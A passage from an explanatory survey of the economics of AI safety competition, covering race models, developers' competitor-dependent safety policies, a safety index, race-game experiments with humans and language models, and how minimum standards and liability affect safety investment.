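If tests are imperfect, the firms can have the opposite problem. When their technologies are alike, each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe, without doing anything itself.

Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), a technology is unsafe with probability 0.6, tests catch 70% of unsafe technologies, the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and L and δ are unchanged. Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, each firm earns 0.040 if both release early. But a firm whose rival releases early can earn 0.160 by waiting, because it enters the market only if the rival's product works. A firm that releases early while its rival waits expects to lose 0.080. Both firms therefore wait, and each earns only 0.016 because tests sometimes miss a dangerous flaw.

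Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It reduces the firms' joint profit but may benefit the public. In this example, an early release causes an accident 60% of the time, while waiting and testing lowers this to 31%. Choi and colleagues show that if the two periods count equally and accidents do enough damage to society, social welfare is highest when nobody releases early. In that case, a race to release early lowers both joint profit and social welfare, while too much waiting lowers only joint profit.

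As the technology becomes more dangerous, the same market can move from a race to release to waiting too long. Choi and colleagues analyse this for L = δ = 1, assuming that firms avoid a race driven by the fear of missing out when they can. A race is then possible only if the share of the market that the first mover keeps, k, exceeds λ/(2 − 2λ), where λ is the probability that the technology is unsafe. This share must be more than 61% when λ is 0.55, and more than 75% when λ is 0.6. If the share is too small for a race, or λ is above two-thirds, firms may wait too long. When λ is above about 0.73, no firm releases early, and this also maximises their joint profit.

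Greater similarity tends to raise the chance of whichever problem the market is prone to. It makes being first more valuable, but it also lets a firm learn more by watching its rival.

Better tests don't reliably solve either problem. They make each firm more willing to wait, but they also make waiting the more profitable choice for both firms together. If a test improves enough to make waiting best for them jointly, but not enough to make each firm wait on its own, it creates a race where there was none. Choi and colleagues treat the precision of the tests as fixed and leave investment in safety to future research. A firm that expected to release early anyway would have little reason to pay for a better test.

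### How much testing a firm would skip

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) lets two firms release at any moment, because a model with two periods can't show whether a firm would skip a week of testing or a year. The firms' products improve over time at a slowing rate and become less harmful as they improve. The first to release gets a fixed share of the market, and profits are worth less the later they come.

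Suppose a product closes about 63% of the remaining gap to its best possible quality each year, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. A monopolist would release after 2.4 years, when the product has reached 91% of its best quality. If the first mover gets 65% of the market, Qi's formula gives a first release at about six months, when the product has reached only 41% of its best quality. If the first mover gets only 55%, the first release still comes much earlier than the monopolist's, at about one year.

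The model's payoffs suggest that one firm releases early while the other waits and releases a safer product, although Qi concludes that both release at this early date. With a first-mover share of 65%, a firm that releases at the same time as its rival earns 0.19, where 1 is the maximum for the whole market. If it lets the rival go first and releases after 2.4 years, it has only 35% of the market but earns 0.25 because its product is much better.

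This result depends on the first mover keeping its 65% however poor its product is. If many users would switch to a better product two years later, rushing would be less profitable. Strong lock-in may therefore be more dangerous before a market opens than afterwards. Once the market is open, lock-in can encourage the leader to invest in safety, as in the earlier example with captive users.

### Selling software first and fixing it later

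Software companies faced a similar choice long before chatbots. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) reproduces an argument that software writers have the tools to make more secure products but little economic incentive to do so. Network effects, customer lock-in, and high fixed and low marginal costs often lead to one firm dominating a software market, so reaching the market first is vital. Anderson and Moore therefore consider the attitude "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets.

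This is close to Bengio's argument about AI, but it is more about when security work happens than how much is done. The worked duopoly allows for both. Strong network effects leave the firms' average safety investment unchanged once the lead is settled, but they make an installed base more valuable, which increases the temptation to skip testing before then.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, explain why early release can make sense even without a rival. Once a company has written a patch, it can send it to every customer at almost no extra cost, whereas a carmaker must pay about the same amount to repair each faulty car. A larger market therefore encourages a software company to release earlier, with more bugs, and to spend more on fixing them later.

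Early release can benefit customers, who get to use the product sooner. Arora and colleagues find that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) find that when there are two firms, the one whose product offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but also invests more in patches.

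A company that runs its AI model on its own computers can patch it as easily as other software, and perhaps more easily, because customers don't have to install anything. If the model gives bad tax advice, releasing early and correcting the mistakes may serve users well. Patches help less when the first failure does most of the damage. Patching a model so that it stops helping with cyberattacks doesn't undo the help it has already given. A company also can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

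Choi and colleagues' model likewise assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. They note that, for a monopolist, an early release has no value as an experiment if the product can't be withdrawn, because the firm can't act on what it learns. Firms that expect they can fix mistakes may therefore release early more often, even when that expectation is wrong.

### Racing for a prize

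Much of the work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

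Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or full safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely. The risk falls as μ grows, because cutting safety then matters less compared with skill. The table gives the chance of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2.

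| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in this example because teams can see when cutting safety would help them win. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. If the leader's capability is higher by Δ, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It has no reason to do so if the leader's safety is at most Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, the highest safety level that meets this condition is 0.3 for a leader that is ahead by 0.3, and 0.6 for one that is ahead by 0.6.

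As in the worked duopoly, a bigger lead makes the leader safer. But this race has no customers to pay for safety, so the leader is safer only because it can take more care and still win.

Second place is also worth more in a market than in a race for a prize. In the duopoly example, the follower earns 29% as much as the leader, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.71 if an accident would leave both firms with nothing. In the race, that enmity would let a team that is ahead by 0.3 raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.42, even without counting any customers that safety attracts. A market is most like a race for a prize when users can't perceive safety and the winner takes nearly all the profit.

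### Why firms might race for a prize not worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. Adding firms makes this race faster and more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same.

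In the model, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, competition makes AGI so dangerous that achieving it has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

As a made-up example, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 150, and that otherwise the winner gains 100. On average, achieving AGI is then worth 40 − 90 = −50 to the winner. A firm that drops out while its rivals carry on still expects to lose 90. If it stays in with a one-in-three chance of winning, it expects to lose only about 77. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but as long as somebody will, it does better by racing. This holds only if the firm's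 own participation adds little to the danger.

Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner, but their effect on safety depends on how many firms are in the market. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. Once the market passes the critical size, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Limiting developers' computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with two or three firms and safer in a more crowded one.

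*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the prize of commercial leadership. In its model, three laboratories each decide how much computing power to devote to research that makes their AI more capable. A laboratory that speeds up gains a better chance of winning the prize but bears only part of the extra risk. In the main scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If one rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

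In the model, competition for leadership accounts for most of this difference. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the total risk, measured as a cumulative hazard, by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for the harm to rivals would, on their own, lead developers to speed up only until another month of delay would lower it by 0.0075.

However, the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model sets the strength of the contest to make laboratories race at that speed. It therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be in such a scenario, but not how strong it actually is. The model also leaves customers out of the laboratories' payoffs, so a laboratory in the model can't win business by being safer.

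### When the danger itself slows a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously instead of competing for a single prize. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, and can speed up or pause at any time. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

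If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, each firm keeps pace with safety research to protect its future profits, even without an agreement. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

For example, suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety research advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research limits profit growth to 5% a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster below 5% a year, both firms earn more by racing together than by slowing down together. This comparison counts only the firms' profits, so a 4% yearly risk might be acceptable to them but completely unacceptable to everyone else. Faster safety research lowers the 5% threshold, because the firms then give up less growth by staying safe.

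In the cautious equilibrium, a follower develops as fast as it can while it is behind, because the risk depends only on the more capable firm. The leader may get some way ahead of safety research, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, both hold back. So cooperation hasn't necessarily failed when a follower rushes.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that cooperation is harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. A longer delay before the rival finds out lets a firm build a bigger lead, which gives it more reason to stop cooperating. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that information makes a race more dangerous, because their teams choose their level of safety only once and learning that a rival is close only encourages them to cut it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep reacting to each other, so a firm that can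 see its rival holding back has less reason to fear that it will fall behind by doing the same.

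## Evidence on how leading and following developers behave

AI developers rarely disclose what they spend on safety, and the figures would be hard to interpret if they did. Engineers who train a model to give fewer false answers make it both safer and more useful, so one company might count their salaries as safety spending and another as product development. Counts of safety staff and of computing power used for safety have the same problem. Testing time is easier to define, but a day of automated tests may cover more than a week of manual testing, or miss problems a human expert would have found.

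Outsiders therefore rely mainly on what companies publish, such as test results, incident reports and rules for handling dangerous models. These publications give some evidence of how safe a developer is, but little evidence of how much it spent on safety.

### Do later entrants score lower?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed evidence available up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table shows the overall scores and the grades in three areas. Risk assessment covers testing models for dangerous abilities. Current harms covers safety benchmarks, safeguards and real incidents, and existential safety covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

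| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

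The three lowest scores belong to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all started in 2023. This fits the idea that later entrants are less safe, but Anthropic is an exception. It released its first chatbot after OpenAI did, yet it already had the highest grade in the previous edition, in late 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was still larger than Anthropic's. Meta is an exception in the other direction, since it could offer AI to the enormous audience of its social networks but scores half as high as Anthropic.

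Followers' rankings also changed in different directions between the two editions, as Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Part of the gap between leaders and followers is in testing and disclosure. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fail on risk assessment, but on current harms they are only slightly behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. For example, it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer its survey, and answering is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which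 measures the company's opinion on policy more than how careful it is.

These choices don't explain the ranking, however. If we leave out the information-sharing area, which contains both indicators, and average the other five letter grades, only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud change places. A more serious problem is that the lower-ranked companies mostly have weaker models and smaller budgets. A company whose model can't help anyone build a weapon has less reason to test for that ability.

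### Rules that depend on rivals

Some developers have written down how their safety requirements depend on what their competitors do. These rules closely resemble the response functions in the worked duopoly example, but they show what a company allows itself to do, not what it has done.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, such as one that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Before lowering them, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is.

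Suppose OpenAI normally requires a safety level of 10 on some scale, and a rival releases a comparable model at 4. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could lower its requirement to anything above 4. The clause therefore lets OpenAI move part of the way toward a rival's lower level, but it doesn't require OpenAI to raise its own level when a rival's is higher. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI released the policy. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the policy was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

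Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they consider the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

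- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
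- If one competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but it won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment resembles the race in which a team far ahead can be careful. The second is a promise to match competitors. But if Anthropic has two careful competitors and one careless one, all close behind it, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in such cases. It also plans to maintain some measures whatever its competitors do, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, but it promises to go further only when it is clearly ahead or when all its closest competitors do the same.

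It isn't clear whether the first commitment now applies. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November, according to which Anthropic has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model probably didn't meet the threshold. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one.

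Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more permissive. When Google DeepMind decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider that similarly capable public models have few safeguards, because its own release then adds little risk. It may also judge its protection against theft adequate if it matches or exceeds that of comparable models. Unlike OpenAI's clause, these passages don't require Google DeepMind to stay safer than the less careful rival.

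Meta and xAI are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has also weakened its commitments to pause. xAI has published danger thresholds but no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one, so it has few commitments to relax when a rival is careless. One of the institute's reviewers thought the problem applied to all the developers, because "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

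| Company | If a rival is less safe | If rivals are safer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May lower its requirements, but must stay safer than the rival | No duty to match in the clause |
| Anthropic | Keeps its basic measures, but promises to delay only if clearly ahead | Promises to match if all close competitors are safe |
| Google DeepMind | May count the rival's weak safeguards in favour of release | May treat matching others' security as enough |

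In the worked duopoly, the follower invests slightly more when the leader invests less. These rules mostly imply the opposite response, on the assumption that safeguards do less good when a rival has none. Suppose 100 people want an AI system's help with an attack. One company's safeguards stop all 100 if every other developer also refuses to help, but only 20 if the other 80 would use a careless rival's model instead. A company that cares about outsiders then has less reason to pay for the safeguards. The worked duopoly omits this effect because its firms care only about profit.

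The reasoning is sound for one company, but it can leave every company less careful, just as two airlines will both skip baggage screening if neither expects the other to screen.

### Did the leaders loosen their rules because of competition?

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced this with the current approach, giving competition as a reason. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

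GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the new policy's public risk reports and considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as an early erosion of the voluntary system, before governments have established a durable alternative. Anthropic can't have started the trend, because OpenAI adopted its clause ten months earlier. The four companies may have copied one another, or each may have found its promise too expensive to keep as its models approached the danger thresholds.

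### Testing that finishes late

If being first is valuable, developers can be expected to neglect the safety work that delays them most. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 policy that it was releasing better models more often than before and needed tests that could keep up. Under the two-step system it introduced, every model covered by the policy goes through automated tests, and experts investigate further when OpenAI's safety advisers ask for more evidence. OpenAI presents the slower investigations as a check on the automated tests, so the change isn't necessarily a cut in testing, but it does show that the pace of release influenced how the company tests.

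OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute recommends evaluating these risks before employees use a model widely. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to internal use, so the others may do no better.

In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy (Anthropic, 2026). It said that the extra time had improved the tests and that the risk was minimal, then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also gave models more time to improve between tests.

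A developer can also publish a risk report on time and still recognise a danger late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Almost four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, and based this on future models instead of current ones.

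The Future of Life Institute found that none of the companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. Uplift trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Trials and reviews both take time, so their absence fits the prediction about delay, but the expense of uplift trials and the risk that an independent review might embarrass the company could also explain it.

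### Safety practices that spread

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google DeepMind became the third leading developer to adopt one, in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such policies, including xAI, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver.

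Some of this was direct borrowing. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy partly inspired its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Meta gets a much lower safety score than OpenAI, so useful ideas can also come from a company that is behind on safety.

Meta has become more thorough about safety. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced a more rigorous version of its policy and published a safety report for its Muse Spark model. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with more detailed analysis of possible threats.

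Developers had more than commercial reasons to copy each other. Several had promised governments in 2024 that they would write safety policies, and American and European laws now require some of the same disclosures. Copying a document also takes little work. The lack of uplift trials and independent reviews suggests that more demanding practices spread much less easily.

### Experiments with race games

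Laboratory games can show how people respond to a rival when researchers control the payoffs. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people play as two companies in an AI race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game and compared them with 341 of the human players.

In each round, both players choose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moves a player's company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe development also brings a higher immediate payoff. An unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe player earns 1 and 0.6 respectively.

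The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the average length is nine rounds. The player who is further ahead wins 100, or the two split it if they are level. The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including earlier earnings. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

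The table uses these rules to calculate what a player can expect to earn when each side makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, being unsafe is always better. At the two higher levels, a player restricted to these two strategies does best by matching the rival, as in the earlier model of firms that race for fear of missing out. But players can also switch between safe and unsafe from round to round. Even at the highest risk level, a player who is unsafe in one of nine rounds, against a rival who is always safe, wins the prize with only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect to earn about 99. The rival can discourage this by becoming unsafe too, so the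 players' reactions to each other matter a great deal.

People made unsafe choices 56% of the time in the first five rounds. An evolutionary model of the game predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. Domingos and Han had committed in advance to comparing these two conditions, but they found no clear difference between them.

People tended to make an unsafe choice when they were behind or when their rival had just made one. In Pham and colleagues' analysis, the rival's previous choice was by far the best predictor of a person's next one. Winners made unsafe choices 16 percentage points more often than losers, but this is partly because unsafe choices move a player forward faster.

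Language models differed widely in how often they made unsafe choices. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each rate comes from 60 sequences of play. These rates don't show how the companies that made the models would behave, and describing the same game differently can change a model's choices.

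Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described its company's executive as fond of risk, it was unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Some models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race.

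The results from human players support the idea that a follower takes more risks and that rivals match each other's carelessness. But the game has no customers who might pay for safety, and players can lose only their rewards from the experiment.

### Which predictions fit the evidence

The evidence only partly supports the worked duopoly's prediction that the larger developer invests more in safety. The newest companies have the lowest ratings, but user base size doesn't explain why Anthropic scores higher than Google DeepMind or Meta. The beliefs of Anthropic's founders and its choice to sell mainly to businesses are at least as plausible explanations.

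The ratings can't test the prediction that a follower cuts its safety investment when the leader increases its own, because the predicted cut in the main example is only an eighth of the leader's increase, far too small to change a letter grade. The companies' rules and the human experiment both suggest that a follower would match the leader instead, though the rules cover lowering safety in response to a careless rival more than raising it in response to a careful one.

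The evidence fits better with the prediction that companies neglect harm to outsiders. All nine companies received their lowest grade, or tied for their lowest, in existential safety. However, this may be the hardest area to do well in, since nobody yet knows how to control an AI system much more capable than people.

This evidence does not show what caused a company's behaviour, because there are only a few leading developers and they differ in age, country, customers and technical ability. New laws, more dangerous models and stronger competition also arrived at about the same time. Even the order of events can mislead. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, and three days later Claude's downloads jumped because the company had stood up to the Pentagon. Someone who knew only the dates might conclude that users reward a developer for loosening its safety rules.

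## Standards, liability, portability and agreements between rivals

Several developers have loosened their voluntary safety rules as competition has grown. A government can set a minimum standard that still applies when a rival is careless, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or reduce the advantage of being first. Developers can also try to slow down together.

### A minimum standard for both developers

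In the duopoly example, the leader invests 0.433 in safety and the follower 0.233. If a regulator requires at least 0.3 from each and the firms still choose at the same time, the follower raises its investment to 0.3. The leader's product then stands out less, so the leader expects slightly fewer users and lowers its investment to 0.425. Average safety across new users still rises, from 0.363 to 0.380.

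The follower's profit hardly changes. The leader knows the standard requires the follower to provide a safety level of at least 0.3, and the leader's small cut then brings the follower enough users to pay for the extra safety. The leader's profit falls by about 4%.

| Minimum standard | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Average across new users | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
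| None | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.363 | 0.751 | 0.218 |
| 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.300 | 0.380 | 0.723 | 0.218 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.169 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.516 | 0.049 |

Once the minimum exceeds 0.41, both firms do exactly what the rule requires. Compliance then costs them the same amount, but the leader spreads that cost over more users. If the minimum exceeds 0.77, the follower can't cover its costs and leaves the market.

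This limits what a standard can achieve. If one more unit of safety is worth as much to outsiders as to users (H = 1), the best common safety level at these market shares is 1. A regulator who required that level would drive out the follower and leave the leader free to raise its price. Publishing testing methods or subsidising tests would lower the cost of compliance and let the follower survive a stricter rule.

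The standard can make the average user less safe if the leader commits to its safety level first. Without the standard, the leader invests 0.496, partly because doing so leads the follower to invest less. A minimum of 0.3 stops the follower from cutting back, so the leader has less reason to invest and chooses 0.425. The follower's users are better protected, but average safety across new users falls from 0.405 to 0.380.

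Uri Ronnen reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991). In Ronnen's model, as in Shaked and Sutton's, customers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and two firms offer different levels to avoid a price war. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve. The other firm also improves, to keep some of its lead, but the gap still narrows. The firms therefore compete harder on price, and customers gain from higher quality and lower prices relative to quality.

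Suppose, for example, that buyers' willingness to pay for a unit of safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that they can choose to buy nothing, and that a safety level of s costs a firm s²/2. Without a rule, the two firms choose safety levels of 0.253 and 0.048. A minimum of 0.08 raises the safer firm's level to 0.260 and lowers its price from 0.108 to 0.097. A standard therefore tends to raise the leader's safety when users differ in how much they value it, and to lower it when they all value it equally. When the firms choose simultaneously, the leader's safety changes little in both examples compared with the follower's improvement.

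A standard matters most for safety that users won't pay for. If safeguards make a product less appealing, neither of two competing firms invests in them without a standard. When a standard covers both firms, both products lose the same appeal, so neither firm loses users to the other. But if it exempts small or foreign developers, users who dislike the safeguards can switch to those developers. The regulator also has to measure safety, and developers may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

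### When one company builds on another's model

For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as taking notes in a clinic. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* examines which of them a minimum standard should cover.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue from the final product. Next, the developer brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further. Either company can walk away, but then neither earns anything.

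In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety. The developer's cost is the square of the level it reaches, and the specialist's cost is the square of the amount it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each receives half of the revenue from an extra unit of safety, so each provides 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeded. The developer can then stop investing in safety, leaving the specialist to provide all 0.49 itself at a cost of 0.240. The specialist's half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still earns just enough to stay in business. The developer spends nothing and earns 0.245, up from 0.188 before the rule. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

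| Minimum required | Developer provides | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety can be larger. With equal shares, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before. A minimum above 0.5 can't lower safety because it requires more than the market provided.

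Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak standard for the specialist will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share. The range of harmful standards is wider when the developer's share is larger. They also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the companies invest in both performance and safety. Standards again backfired when they were just below the level the market would have provided and applied mainly to the specialist.

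The last row of the table shows how rules for both companies can help both. An extra unit of safety raises their joint revenue by 1, but the company that provides it receives only half, so without a rule both invest too little and earn less than they could. A promise to invest more wouldn't fix this, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by investing 0.25 than the agreed 0.5. A rule that requires each to invest 0.5 raises both profits by a third, which gives companies in this position a reason to ask for regulation.

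The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version of the paper in 2026. A revised abstract warns about weak rules that fall "predominantly" on specialists, whereas the first version warned about rules on specialists alone. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that a rule for the downstream company can make it do more while the upstream developer does less, so the product may be no safer. Laufer therefore thinks regulators should ask what each company needs to contribute, instead of looking for the one company best placed to prevent harm.

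### Why the same rule doesn't backfire in Tsoy's model

Tsoy also studies a provider and the firms that build on its model, but finds that a minimum standard never lowers safety, mainly because these firms make up for any shortfall in the provider's work even without a rule. In the earlier example, each firm wants safety data worth 100 points in total. The provider's data are worth 50, so each firm collects another 50. A minimum of 80 changes nothing, because the firms would reach 100 whatever the provider did.

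In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model, by contrast, an unregulated specialist adds the same 0.25 however little the developer has done. If the developer does less, the final product is less safe and brings in less revenue, which discourages the developer from cutting its work. The standard removes part of this penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall.

Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after it has invested, which discourages it from leaving the work to its customers, as a stricter standard might otherwise tempt it to do. If the minimum is 120, each firm has to collect 70 data points itself instead of 50. If the provider did less, its customers would have to spend more on data and would agree to pay it less. In the other model, the companies fix their revenue shares before either invests, so the developer doesn't share the specialist's extra costs.

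Which model is more realistic therefore depends on how AI companies do business. A developer with long, fixed-price contracts can shift safety work to its customers more easily than one that has to renegotiate often. Competition between developers also matters, since a specialist that earns almost nothing with one developer's AI model has a strong reason to try another's. Both papers leave this competition out of their main models.

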